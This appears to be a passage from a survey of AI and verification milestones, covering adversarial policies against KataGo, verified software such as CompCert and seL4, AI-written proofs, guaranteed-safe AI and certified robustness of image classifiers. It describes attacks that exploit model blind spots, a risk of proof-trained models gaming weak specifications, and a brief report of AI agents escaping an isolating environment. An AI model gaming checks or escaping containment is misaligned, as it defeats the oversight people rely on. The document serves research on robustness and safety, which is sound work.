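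The connection with AlphaFold is looser. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, and it earned Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a share of a Nobel Prize in 2024. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that the problem seemed very similar to Go, because there are far too many possible shapes to try and a network could learn which ones were worth considering. But the programs work quite differently. The first AlphaFold had no opponent and no tree of moves. *Before and after AlphaFold2* explains that it used a convolutional network to predict the distances between parts of a protein, then gradually adjusted a shape until it fitted the predictions.

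AlphaFold entered CASP, a contest held every two years to predict protein structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet revealed. In 2018 it gave the best prediction for 25 of 43 proteins, while the runner-up had the best for three. Its median error was still 6.6 ångströms, several times the width of an atom and too large for many biologists' purposes. *Starting at Go* (Rothman, 2023) reports that the team pushed this design as far as it could, concluded that it would never be accurate enough, and started again. For the next six months to a year, the new version was worse than the old one. By the 2020 contest, its median error had fallen to 0.96 ångströms.

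The paper on that second version, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, lists the main ideas behind it, such as a new way to combine information from related proteins and the repeated refinement of each prediction. Self-play and tree search are not among them. AlphaFold learned partly from its own predictions, but it depended on well over 100,000 structures that biologists had determined by experiment over about 50 years. Self-play could not have replaced those structures, because no set of rules lets a computer quickly check whether a predicted shape is right.

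AlphaFold therefore seems to owe little to AlphaGo's specific method. AlphaGo may have helped a good deal in other ways, by giving DeepMind experience with large networks and the confidence to attempt a famous problem. Rothman quotes Hassabis as saying that the protein project started roughly on the day the team returned from Seoul. Nobody can know whether AlphaFold would have appeared as soon without the match. AlphaProof is better evidence that the solution to a milestone can be reused, while AlphaFold is better evidence that reaching one can keep a capable team together and give it ambition.

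### Beating a superhuman program

AlphaGo and its successors earned their reputation against opponents who were trying to play good Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, instead trained an opponent to look for mistakes in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns much as AlphaZero does. The attacker made only legal moves. During training, it could query KataGo's network for its move in any position, but it couldn't see the weights.

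The first attacker got KataGo to end the game while KataGo was behind on points. Training this attacker took only 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, but the attack worked only when KataGo looked ahead very little or not at all. The team blocked the attack and trained another attacker, which found a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until the whole ring is one move from capture.

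This attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, though it was trained with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Yet the attacker plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs. Human experts have learned its strategy and used it, without a computer's help, to beat several of the top programs.

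A program that trains by playing itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots, so millions of practice games can fail to expose a simple trick. If it has not learned that a ring is vulnerable, neither side will attack the ring, and the program never learns to defend it. In theory, self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but that result applies to an idealised form of self-play.

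No set of Elo ratings can describe these results. The attacker would need a higher rating than KataGo, KataGo a higher one than an amateur, and the amateur a higher one than the attacker. ImageNet rankings stayed mostly the same on new photographs, but the ranking of game-playing programs can change completely when the opponent looks for weaknesses. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports a similar result for a computer card game. Agents that were closely matched against each other were 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them, though the opponent was trained only once against each agent.

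Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tried to fix the problem. They chose Go because it seemed especially favourable for making an AI system robust. The programs are far better than people, an attacker can only place stones, and learning to resist an opponent is already part of learning to play. The ring attack was also a clear first target, because a person can easily teach a novice to defend against it.

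KataGo's developer had already begun one defence, by starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions with rings. The improved KataGo never lost to the original attacker. But Tseng and colleagues trained that attacker further, using 8% of the computation that had gone into the defence, and it then won 92% of its games with only a slight variation on the ring. Another attacker won 91% of its games with a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions stops it from recovering.

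For the second defence, the team alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final program beat nearly every attack it had practised against. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defended program's computation, then won 81% of games when the program ran 512 search steps per move, but only 4% when it ran 4,096. The attacker from the last round, which had used 26% as much computation as the program, still won 42% of games when the program ran 65,536 steps per move.

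The third defence was a different kind of network. KataGo's developer suspected that convolutional networks, which combine information from small patches of the board, had trouble with large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly, and estimated that it reached the level of the best human players. A retrained ring attacker beat it in 78% of games.

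The defences did increase the computation needed for an attack, and the attackers had advantages that they might lack in practice. They could query the program's network freely and train against a version that never changed. Defending against any one known attack also took relatively little computation. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program might eventually become robust if it trained against a much larger and more varied collection of attacks, or against many kinds of opponent instead of copies of itself.

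Because the setting was so favourable, the failure is stronger evidence against these defences than a failure on a harder problem would be. A team that can't make a Go program robust with them has less reason to expect them to work on a language model, whose users can type anything. Making the programs stronger didn't remove the weakness, and training removed only part of it. The programs trained on a great many rings and still lost to slightly different ones, whereas a beginner who has heard the trick explained once can defend against rings of any shape.

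## Proving a small real system correct: verified software

Training and testing both rely on examples, so they can miss an input that makes the system fail, as KataGo's defenders found. A mathematical proof can cover every possible input. Alan Turing suggested checking programs by mathematical reasoning in 1949, but researchers needed another sixty years, and several smaller goals, to do it for large, useful programs.

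### What a proof about a program establishes

To prove a program correct, someone first has to write a *specification*, a precise statement of what the program must do. Suppose a program should return the larger of two whole numbers, *a* and *b*, and a programmer specifies only that the result must be at least *a* and at least *b*. A program that ignores its inputs and always returns 2,147,483,647, the largest number that fits in a common 32-bit format, also meets this specification. Someone could prove that it does without making a mistake, even though the program is useless.

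The programmer can repair the specification by adding that the result must equal *a* or *b*. One program that meets the new specification returns *a* if *a* > *b* and returns *b* otherwise. The proof has two cases. If *a* > *b*, the result is *a*, which is at least as large as both inputs and equal to one of them. Otherwise, *b* is at least as large as *a*, and the result is *b*, which meets the conditions for the same reasons. Testing every pair of 32-bit numbers instead would take about 585 years at a billion pairs per second.

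A proof also needs an accurate description of the machine. Another programmer might subtract *b* from *a* and return *a* if the difference is positive. This always works in ordinary arithmetic, but if *a* is 2 billion and *b* is −2 billion, the difference is 4 billion, which is too large for a signed 32-bit integer. A typical processor wraps it round to about −295 million, and the program returns the wrong number. A proof that treated the computer's numbers as ordinary integers would miss this error.

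Proofs about real programs are too long for people to check reliably, so researchers write them with a *proof assistant*, a program that checks every step. AlphaProof uses one called Lean. The projects below mostly used two older ones, Coq and Isabelle.

### Hoare's challenge and the first pilot project

A compiler translates the code people write into instructions a processor can run. In *The Verifying Compiler* (2003), the computer scientist Tony Hoare challenged researchers to build a compiler that would also prove, before a program ran, that the program met the conditions its programmers had written into it. Researchers had abandoned this goal in the 1970s, when computers were too weak to support the proofs. Among other grand challenges in computing, Hoare listed a championship chess program as completed and a professional-standard Go program as too difficult.

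Hoare judged his proposal against 17 criteria for a good grand challenge, including whether researchers could measure success at any time, whether they could divide the work into intermediate goals, and whether the work would be useful even if the project as a whole failed. He proposed to measure progress by how many lines of code researchers had verified, how much they had specified about those lines, and how they had checked them. A specification could cover only a program's structural soundness, some of what it should do, or all of it. The checking could range from testing, through proofs by hand and computer-assisted proofs, to fully automatic proof. A team could therefore make measurable progress by specifying one piece of code more fully or checking it more rigorously.

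He looked forward to commercial software with an 80% chance of needing no corrections in its first ten years. Two years later, in *The Verifying Compiler, a Grand Challenge for Computing Research*, Hoare (2005) hoped to meet the challenge within fifty years of its first proposal, or by about 2020. That deadline has passed, and most commercial software still comes without proofs of correctness.

The organisers began with much smaller projects. GC6's *Pilot Projects*, a guide from one of the groups behind the effort, recommends choosing a system that is too complex for testing and code review to show that it is correct, but simple enough for a dedicated team to specify, design and verify in two or three years. Success should also matter to people outside the field.

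The first pilot project was Mondex, a smart card that held electronic money. *The certification of the Mondex electronic purse to ITSEC Level E6* (Woodcock, Stepney and colleagues, 2008) reports that the card's designers had already written mathematical models of it and proved that the models met the security requirements, which earned the card the highest available level of certification. An *Editorial* in the journal *Formal Aspects of Computing* reports that eight research groups then tried to produce versions of the proof that a computer could check.

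As with ImageNet, every group in this milestone worked on the same problem, so they could compare their tools. They also knew it had a solution. Even so, Freitas and Woodcock (2008), in *Mechanising Mondex with Z/Eves*, found problems in the original specification and some missing *invariants* (conditions that must stay true as a system runs). Experts had missed these during the strictest evaluation then available. The group using the KIV proof assistant extended the proof beyond the original task, to a working program for smart cards.

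### CompCert: a compiler that preserves meaning

Hoare's verifying compiler would check other people's programs, but he didn't require anyone to verify the compiler itself. Xavier Leroy took on that problem in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009). A mistake in a compiler can turn a program that has been proved correct into faulty machine code. Leroy's compiler, CompCert, translates a large subset of the C programming language into code for a processor common in aircraft.

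The specification doesn't mention what any particular program is for. It requires only that translation preserve the program's behaviour:

if Comp(*S*) = OK(*C*) and *S* ⇓ *B*, then *C* ⇓ *B*

Here *S* is the original program, *C* is the compiled code, and *S* ⇓ *B* means that running *S* produces behaviour *B*. The behaviour includes everything the program exchanges with the outside world and whether it ever stops. The theorem does not cover programs that "go wrong", for example by reading past the end of a list.

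Leroy points out that a compiler would satisfy this theorem even if it rejected every program with an error message. He treats this as a matter of quality, not correctness, and relies on ordinary testing to show that the compiler accepts the programs people care about. The proof is meant to ensure that the compiler never silently produces wrong code.

Leroy made the proof manageable by dividing the CompCert compiler into 14 steps, with eight intermediate languages between the original code and the final instructions. If each step preserves a program's behaviour, so does the whole sequence. One difficult step assigns values to registers, the small amount of storage that a processor can access fastest. The compiler must never give the same register to two values that the program needs at the same time. A good assignment is hard to find but easy to check, so CompCert uses an unverified procedure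 to find it and a verified one to check it, and stops if the check fails.

The development took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq, of which 14% define the compiler and 76% are the proof. In a small set of tests, the compiled programs ran 12% slower than those from GCC, a widely used compiler, at its second level of optimisation. Researchers first proved a compiler correct in 1967, but that compiler handled only arithmetic expressions. Leroy used standard compiling techniques from the early 1990s, so the advance was in how much of a usable compiler the proof covered.

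The proof left four things for users to trust:

- the formal descriptions of C and of the processor's instructions
- the unverified parts of CompCert, including the parser that reads the original code and the assembler that produces the final binary
- the software that turned the Coq development into a program that could run
- Coq itself

Leroy worried least about Coq and most about the formal descriptions, because nobody can prove that a mathematical description of C matches the official C standard and users' understanding of the language.

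### seL4: a kernel that follows its specification

An operating system's kernel is the part with unrestricted access to the hardware, so a fault there can undermine everything else on the computer. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved the correctness of a kernel with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. It was a *microkernel*, which leaves as much as possible to ordinary programs that run outside it.

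They wrote an abstract specification of what each request to the kernel should do, then a much more detailed version that described the kernel's data structures and algorithms. They proved that the detailed version behaves only in ways the abstract one allows, and that the C code behaves only in ways the detailed version allows. The C code therefore obeys the abstract specification. The proof covers every possible action by the programs running on the kernel, including malicious ones. As long as the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel can't crash or get stuck in an endless loop, and no program can take control of it by overflowing its memory.

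The team designed the kernel so that they could prove things about it. It ran on a single processor and mostly ignored interruptions while working, because proofs about several activities at once are much harder. It also let other programs decide how to divide up memory. These choices did little harm to its speed. Sending a message took 224 processor cycles, compared with 206 for a similar kernel that used hand-written assembly code. The original proof did not cover the fast message code, but Klein, Andronick and colleagues later verified it in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*.

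Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20. Nine of those 20 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 23 lines for every line of C. The team expected that proving a similar kernel would take them only six person-years.

Before the team began verifying the kernel's C code in earnest, students had used the kernel in projects and engineers had started adapting it to another processor. Between them they had found 16 defects. The team found another 144 during the proof. Most were simple slips, such as typing errors, but many could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

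Changes to the kernel could take a lot of work. The team added a simple new request in a day and updated the proof in less than a week. But a feature that changed less than 5% of the code broke assumptions throughout the proof, and repairing it took about a person-year.

The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the assembly code and 1,200 lines of boot code were correct. The later work removed the need to trust the compiler by proving that the kernel's binary code matched the C. A separate assumption is that the specification describes what people want. NICTA (2009), the Australian laboratory behind the project, listed "secure" among the things the proof did not imply. Klein and colleagues accept that a cynic could say the proof shows that the code has exactly the same bugs as the specification. They reply that the specification is a third the length of the code and much easier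 to reason about. They had also separately proved security properties of the kernel's access control system, and the later work connected such proofs to the code.

### What outside testers found

People who prove their own software correct may overlook the same problems its designers did. Two outside groups have checked how reliable such proofs are.

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes a program that generates random C programs. The researchers compiled each one with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one compiler's version gave a different answer from the others, that compiler was probably wrong. The method needs no list of correct answers, but every test program must have only one possible meaning. The C standard leaves the result of 191 kinds of operation undefined, and the generator had to avoid them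 all.

Over three years the team reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers. They crashed every compiler they tested and made every one silently produce wrong code, including CompCert at first. Six bugs in CompCert could give wrong answers, such as by treating −1 as larger than 1 in certain comparisons, but all six were in the unverified code that first processes the program. Two more bugs came from its description of the processor. Leroy had not specified that a certain number must fit into 16 bits, so CompCert sometimes generated an instruction that the processor couldn't represent. The assembler caught these errors.

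Leroy extended the proof to cover more of the early processing. The team then tested the new version of CompCert for about six years of computer time and found no case where it produced wrong code. They had found errors in the optimising stages of every other compiler they tested, but none in CompCert's. The tests did not use decimal numbers or text, so they can't rule out faults in how CompCert handles them, but they concentrated on the stages where other compilers failed most often.

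*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each runs on several computers that must keep their data consistent even if messages go missing, and Verdi and IronFleet must also handle computer crashes. The rules for doing this, called protocols, are notoriously hard to program correctly. The researchers searched for more than eight months and found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols. A year of bug reports for four similar unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs. They warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems were much larger and had many more users.

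| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi crashed if a client's request arrived in two pieces |
| Specification | 2 | A check in Chapar tested the wrong variable, so it always passed |
| Verification tools | 3 | If IronFleet's prover crashed, its build tool reported success |

The other specification bug is a real example of the same problem as the program that always returns 2,147,483,647. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, so IronFleet included code to ignore repeated requests. Without it, a request to add one to a counter could add two. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this code by changing seven lines, and the system still passed verification because the specification did not require it to carry out each request only once. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew this and did not consider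 it a bug. They interpreted the guarantee differently, and they added a comment clarifying its limits.

Fonseca and colleagues turned this trick into a general test. Their tool disables random parts of a program and tries to verify what remains. If the proof still succeeds, either the disabled part was unnecessary or the specification omits something the program does. The test can find gaps that no one had noticed, but it can't find a requirement that both the programmers and the specification's writers forgot.

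### The 1979 objection

Many computer scientists once thought that nobody would ever verify a program as large as CompCert or seL4. The best-known argument for this came from De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues have read the proof, explained it to each other, simplified it and used it elsewhere, not because someone has written down a chain of logical steps. They thought nobody would do this with a proof about a program, because the proof would be long, shallow and extremely boring.

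They also considered software too changeable and untidy to prove correct. Specifications of real systems could change daily, and they saw no reason to believe a proof would survive a change to even one line of the program. They considered automatic verification no more promising. Any real program would contain errors, they argued, so a verifier would never return the message "VERIFIED."

They were wrong about that. Nobody needs to read all 200,000 lines of the seL4 proof, because a small program can check them. Proofs can also be updated when the code changes, although the seL4 team found that the work this takes varies a great deal. A social process did develop, but mostly around the tools, specifications and libraries. The groups working on Mondex compared their methods much as mathematicians do. A post on Lipton's own blog, *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), reproduced the passage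 in which Yang and colleagues describe their failure to break CompCert.

Another argument by De Millo and colleagues has held up better. Someone has to turn an informal idea of what people want into a formal program, and that step can't itself be a formal proof. The specification bugs in IronFleet and Chapar arose at this step. De Millo and colleagues also feared what they called the Titanic effect, in which designers who believe a system can't fail remove its protections against failure. They noted that the designers of one programming language had made no special provision for handling errors because they expected people to verify every program written in it.

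The computer scientist Leslie Lamport gives the 1979 paper a similarly mixed review in his notes on a *Letter to the Editor* that responded to it. He credits the paper with some excellent observations but thinks it offered a false choice between engineering that ignores verification and a version of verification that only its most naive supporters believed in.

### AI systems that write the proofs

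If proving an 8,700-line kernel correct takes 20 person-years, few companies will pay for it. AI may change this by writing the proofs, because a proof assistant can check a proof without anyone having to trust the AI that wrote it.

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked language models to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, a language whose tools fill in much of the proof automatically, but only 27% in Lean. Most of the problems were small compared with a kernel or a compiler.

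AI systems have since completed much larger proofs in mathematics. In 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Axiom Math announced one for the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages.

These results suggest that writing proofs could soon stop being the main obstacle to verifying software. They are weaker evidence about writing specifications. Mathematicians agreed long ago on what Fermat's Last Theorem states, and it fits on one line. The specification of seL4 took about four person-months to write and fills 4,900 lines, and its developers had to decide what belonged in it.

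Making proofs easier to produce could even make a weak specification more dangerous. A programmer asked for a function that returns the larger of two numbers would be unlikely to write one that always returns 2,147,483,647, even if the specification allowed it. But a model trained to pass a proof checker is rewarded for any program that passes, which is another instance of Goodhart's law. Fonseca's technique of disabling parts of a program would be a useful defence, since a model could apply it to thousands of specifications.

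### Proving that an AI system is safe

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose applying the same approach to AI systems by combining a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and the safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee can be probabilistic, such as a limit on how often something bad will happen.

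Suppose an AI system controls part of an electricity grid. The world model would describe how switching a power station on or off affects the rest of the grid, and the specification might require the grid's frequency to stay within half a hertz of its normal value. The verifier would have to prove that the AI's plan keeps the frequency in that range for any change in demand that the model allows. If the verifier couldn't prove this, an ordinary controller could take over.

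The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, directed by Dalrymple, to develop this idea. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", a system that would use advanced AI to help write world models and proofs, and would let another AI act only within limits that people had approved. The first trials were to be in industries such as energy, where engineers already have good models and clear limits.

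The most common objection is that nobody can write a specification for "harm". Engineers can define a safe frequency for a grid, but a general-purpose assistant can harm people by deceiving them, giving bad medical advice or helping with a crime, and the same sentence may be harmful to one person and useful to another. Hoare anticipated a version of this problem in a short 2003 summary of his challenge, where he wrote that the use of a verifying compiler would be limited only by an assessment of the costs and benefits of fully formalising what counts as correct. People don't agree on what counts as harm, so they have no agreed criterion to formalise.

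The world model may be even harder. Leroy was describing a processor that people had designed and documented in detail, and he still left out the size of one number. A model of how an assistant's advice affects its users would have to cover human psychology and connect words such as "injury" to whatever the model represents, which is the difficulty MIRI had with diamonds. A flawless proof based on a bad model could still give people false confidence.

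Supporters reasonably reply that safety doesn't require a complete definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues treat a specification of everything people want in every situation as the most ambitious end of a range. Nearer the other end, developers could use narrow rules that forbid some harmless actions along with the harmful ones. For example, a laboratory could refuse to make any DNA sequence that resembles that of a virus on a list of dangerous ones, without defining harm in general. Such rules work best where a machine has a limited set of actions and people can tolerate some unnecessary refusals. They work less well for an assistant that mainly writes text, because almost any rule strict enough to prevent harm would also prevent much of its useful work.

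Developers can also verify the ordinary software around an AI system. A kernel like seL4 can restrict which files and devices a program may use, and the proof holds whether the program is a text editor or an AI agent. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from an environment that was supposed to isolate them, so stronger barriers would clearly be useful. A proof about the barrier would still depend on the hardware and on people configuring it correctly, and it would not cover the content of messages that developers chose to let through.

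To prove something about the neural network itself, researchers have had to choose properties much narrower than safety, such as that a small change to an image never changes the network's answer.

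## Replacing a vague property with a provable one: robustness certificates

In 2013 Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could get past a classifier by deliberately altering its input. Szegedy and colleagues found that for image classifiers the alteration could be too small for people to notice. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces a decade of research back to these two results. The worry was broad because people already had reasons to fool classifiers that filtered spam, detected malware or recognised faces. But nobody can prove that a classifier can't be fooled without first specifying what the attacker is allowed to do.

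### The condition

Researchers settled on a narrow rule. The attacker starts with an ordinary image, *x*, and may replace it with any image *x*′ within a set distance, ε. The classifier *f* is robust at *x* if

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ with *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ ε

The rule needs a way to measure the distance *d*. A computer stores an image as a list of brightness values, each with 256 possible levels. Researchers usually rescale these values to run from 0 to 1. One common measure, written ℓ<sub>∞</sub>, is the largest change to any single value. Another, ℓ<sub>2</sub>, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an attacker changes one value by 0.3 and another by 0.4, the ℓ<sub>∞</sub> distance is 0.4 and the ℓ<sub>2</sub> distance is 0.5. A typical ℓ<sub>∞</sub> limit is 8/255, which lets the attacker change every value by up to eight levels.

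A certificate is a proof that the condition holds for a particular image and distance. It shows that the answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. If a network mistakes a cat for a truck, a certificate guarantees only that it will make the same mistake on every image within that distance. Researchers therefore report *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and for which they can prove robustness at the chosen distance.

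Brau and colleagues stress that a model can be robust without anyone being able to prove it, or easy to analyse but not robust. Certified accuracy counts only images with both a robust answer and a proof, so it is a lower bound on the model's true robust accuracy. Accuracy against a particular attack is an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed where that one failed.

### Why researchers wanted proofs

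For several years the upper limits on robustness kept falling, as researchers reported defences with high accuracy against the known attacks and others then broke them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that one leading conference had accepted that year. All nine were supposed to work even against an attacker who knew everything about the network, but none came with a proof.

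Standard attacks use the network's *gradient*, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the answer. Seven of the defences relied on making this gradient missing, random or misleading, so the attacks failed even though images that fooled the network still existed. Athalye and colleagues worked around this and broke six of the seven completely and the other one partly, while keeping to the distance limits that each defence's designers had chosen. Four of the defences ended up with an accuracy of 0%.

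The two defences that didn't rely on this effect both used *adversarial training*, in which developers attack the network during training and teach it the right answers to the altered images. The better one kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, at a distance of about 8/255. This was evidence of robustness only against the attacks that people had tried.

Even a thorough test can miss a failure. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes a strong attack that tried to make a network misread a handwritten eight. It failed in ten attempts of 200 steps each, but an exhaustive search of the same range of changes to the image found a version that the network read as a two. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to show that no attack can work, because an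 attacker needs only one that does.

### Interval bound propagation

Gowal and colleagues used a simple kind of proof called *interval bound propagation*, which follows a range of possible values through the network instead of a single value.

Suppose an image has two values, *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, and an attacker may change each by up to 0.1. Then *x* lies in [0.9, 1.1] and *y* in [−0.1, 0.1]. If the network's score for "cat" is 2*x* − 3*y*, the first term lies in [1.8, 2.2] and the second adds or subtracts at most 0.3, so the score lies in [1.5, 2.5]. If the score for "dog" is *x* + *y*, it lies in [0.8, 1.2]. The lowest possible cat score, 1.5, is higher than the highest possible dog score, 1.2, so no allowed change can turn the answer into "dog".

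In a real network, this calculation repeats at each layer. Between layers, the network usually replaces negative numbers with zero, which turns the range [−0.7, 0.7] into [0, 0.7]. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

The method takes little compute because it ignores how the numbers depend on each other. If the attacker may change each value by 0.15, the cat score could be as low as 1.25 and the dog score as high as 1.3, so the method can't certify the image. But the cat score is lowest when *x* is 0.85, and the dog score is highest when *x* is 1.15, and *x* can't be both at once. The cat score minus the dog score is *x* − 4*y*, which never falls below 0.25, so the attacker can't change the answer. The method never certifies an image whose classification an attacker could change, but it fails to certify many that are robust. Gowal and colleagues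 avoid this error in the last layer by calculating the difference directly. The ranges still widen in earlier layers, and for an ordinary deep network they soon become too wide to prove anything.

Their solution was to train the network so that the crude method would work on it. For each training image, they calculated the worst case that the ranges allowed, with the lowest score for the right category and the highest for all the others. They then trained the network to minimise

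κ × (error on the original image) + (1 − κ) × (error in the worst case)

Training began with κ = 1 and no allowed change to the image, then gradually gave more weight to the worst case and allowed larger changes. The network adapted until the simple ranges were close to the true ones. Training this way raised the best certified accuracy for a single network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from about 22% to 32%, beating methods that used much more sophisticated mathematics. The seL4 team had similarly designed its kernel to be easy to verify.

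The approach did much worse on harder images. On ImageNet images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, with changes of at most one brightness step, certified accuracy was about 6%, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

### Randomised smoothing

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) added random noise to many copies of an image, ran an ordinary network on each copy and took the most common answer. The certificate applies to that answer and requires no analysis of the network, which can be of any size or design.

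The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the network gives the winning answer on a share *p* of noisy copies, and *p* is more than half, the vote can't change within an ℓ<sub>2</sub> distance of

*R* = σ × Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*)

Here Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.99 becomes about 2.33.

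The guarantee has to hold for any network that is right on a share *p* of the noisy copies, so Cohen and colleagues work out the worst such network. An attacker who moves the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. For an attack in a given direction, they show that the worst network has a straight boundary at right angles to that direction, with the correct answer on one side and a wrong answer on the other. If 99% of the cloud is on the correct side, its centre is 2.33 standard deviations from the boundary, and the attacker has to move it that far before half the copies get the wrong answer. If the noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.5, that distance is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

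This is a small distance for a large image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a change of length 1.16 spread evenly over them alters each by about three-quarters of one brightness step. The attacker can also concentrate a change of length 1.0 to turn one value from black to full brightness, or to alter 1,000 values by eight steps each. But the certificate doesn't cover a change of eight steps to every value, which has an ℓ<sub>2</sub> length of about 12.

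Smoothing gave researchers the first useful certificates on full-size ImageNet pictures. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at a distance of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. Larger distances need more noise, which makes the pictures harder to recognise, so the ordinary accuracy of the systems used at these distances fell from 67% to 57% to 44%. Each certificate took 110 seconds and 100,000 noisy copies of the picture. Because those copies are only a sample of the possible noise patterns, each certificate had up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Later work has reduced the computation needed, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) includes tests on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer.

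### How far certified accuracy has come

A third approach limits a network's sensitivity by design. Designers build every layer so that its output never changes by more than its input does, meaning that its *Lipschitz constant* is at most 1. A certificate then takes only one run of the network. If the top two scores are 3.0 and 1.6, no change to the input within an ℓ<sub>2</sub> distance of 1.4 ÷ √2, or about 0.99, can change the answer. Most earlier networks of this type had at most 32 million weights. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained versions with one to two billion on ImageNet. At a distance of 1.0, certified accuracy was up to eight percentage points higher than for earlier networks.

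Progress on CIFAR-10 has been slow. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives recent results for networks trained with methods derived from interval bound propagation. The last column shows the share of images for which a leading verification program found neither a proof nor a counterexample within 1,000 seconds.

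| Images | Largest change per value | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet (200 categories) | 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Certified accuracy at 8/255 is therefore only about three or four points higher than in 2018. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes Lipschitz methods as clearly the best at that distance, so 35.5% may not be the record. Certification also greatly reduces ordinary accuracy. The certified network at 8/255 classifies 57% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 95% for an undefended network that Athalye and colleagues trained in 2018.

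The first two rows show a problem with the measure. The wide network has higher ordinary accuracy than the standard one but lower certified accuracy. If it were robust on all its undecided images, its true robust accuracy would be almost 75%, compared with at most 73% for the standard network. So nobody knows which network is more robust. Certified accuracy depends on how easy a network is to analyse as well as how robust it is, so researchers trying to raise it have a reason to prefer small, simple networks. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), recent work still normally uses a seven-layer network.

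### The verification competition

Researchers have compared their verification programs since 2020 in an annual contest, VNN-COMP, which closely follows the common task method. The organisers run every program on hardware of equal cost. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that entrants that year had to fix their settings before seeing the final test problems. A program earns ten points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

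Exact verification is NP-complete for common networks, so the running time of every known method grows exponentially in the worst case. The best programs first calculate tighter ranges than simple interval methods give. If those ranges don't settle the question, the program splits it into cases, such as whether a certain neuron's output is zero or positive, and recalculates the ranges for each.

α,β-CROWN won in 2026, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. A deliberately simple program settled 1,551 by trying a standard attack and then two existing methods of calculating ranges. This suggests that many of the problems are too easy to measure further progress. Vibecheck came second, with 2,279 points to the winner's 2,344. Two researchers at Stony Brook University made it in two months using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

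The networks ranged from about a hundred weights to 138 million. The largest, a well-known ImageNet classifier, appeared in only 18 problems, and some of those allowed only one pixel to change. Size is also a poor guide to difficulty. One set of problems used two vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models. Its designers kept both below 80,000 weights because such networks are so hard to verify.

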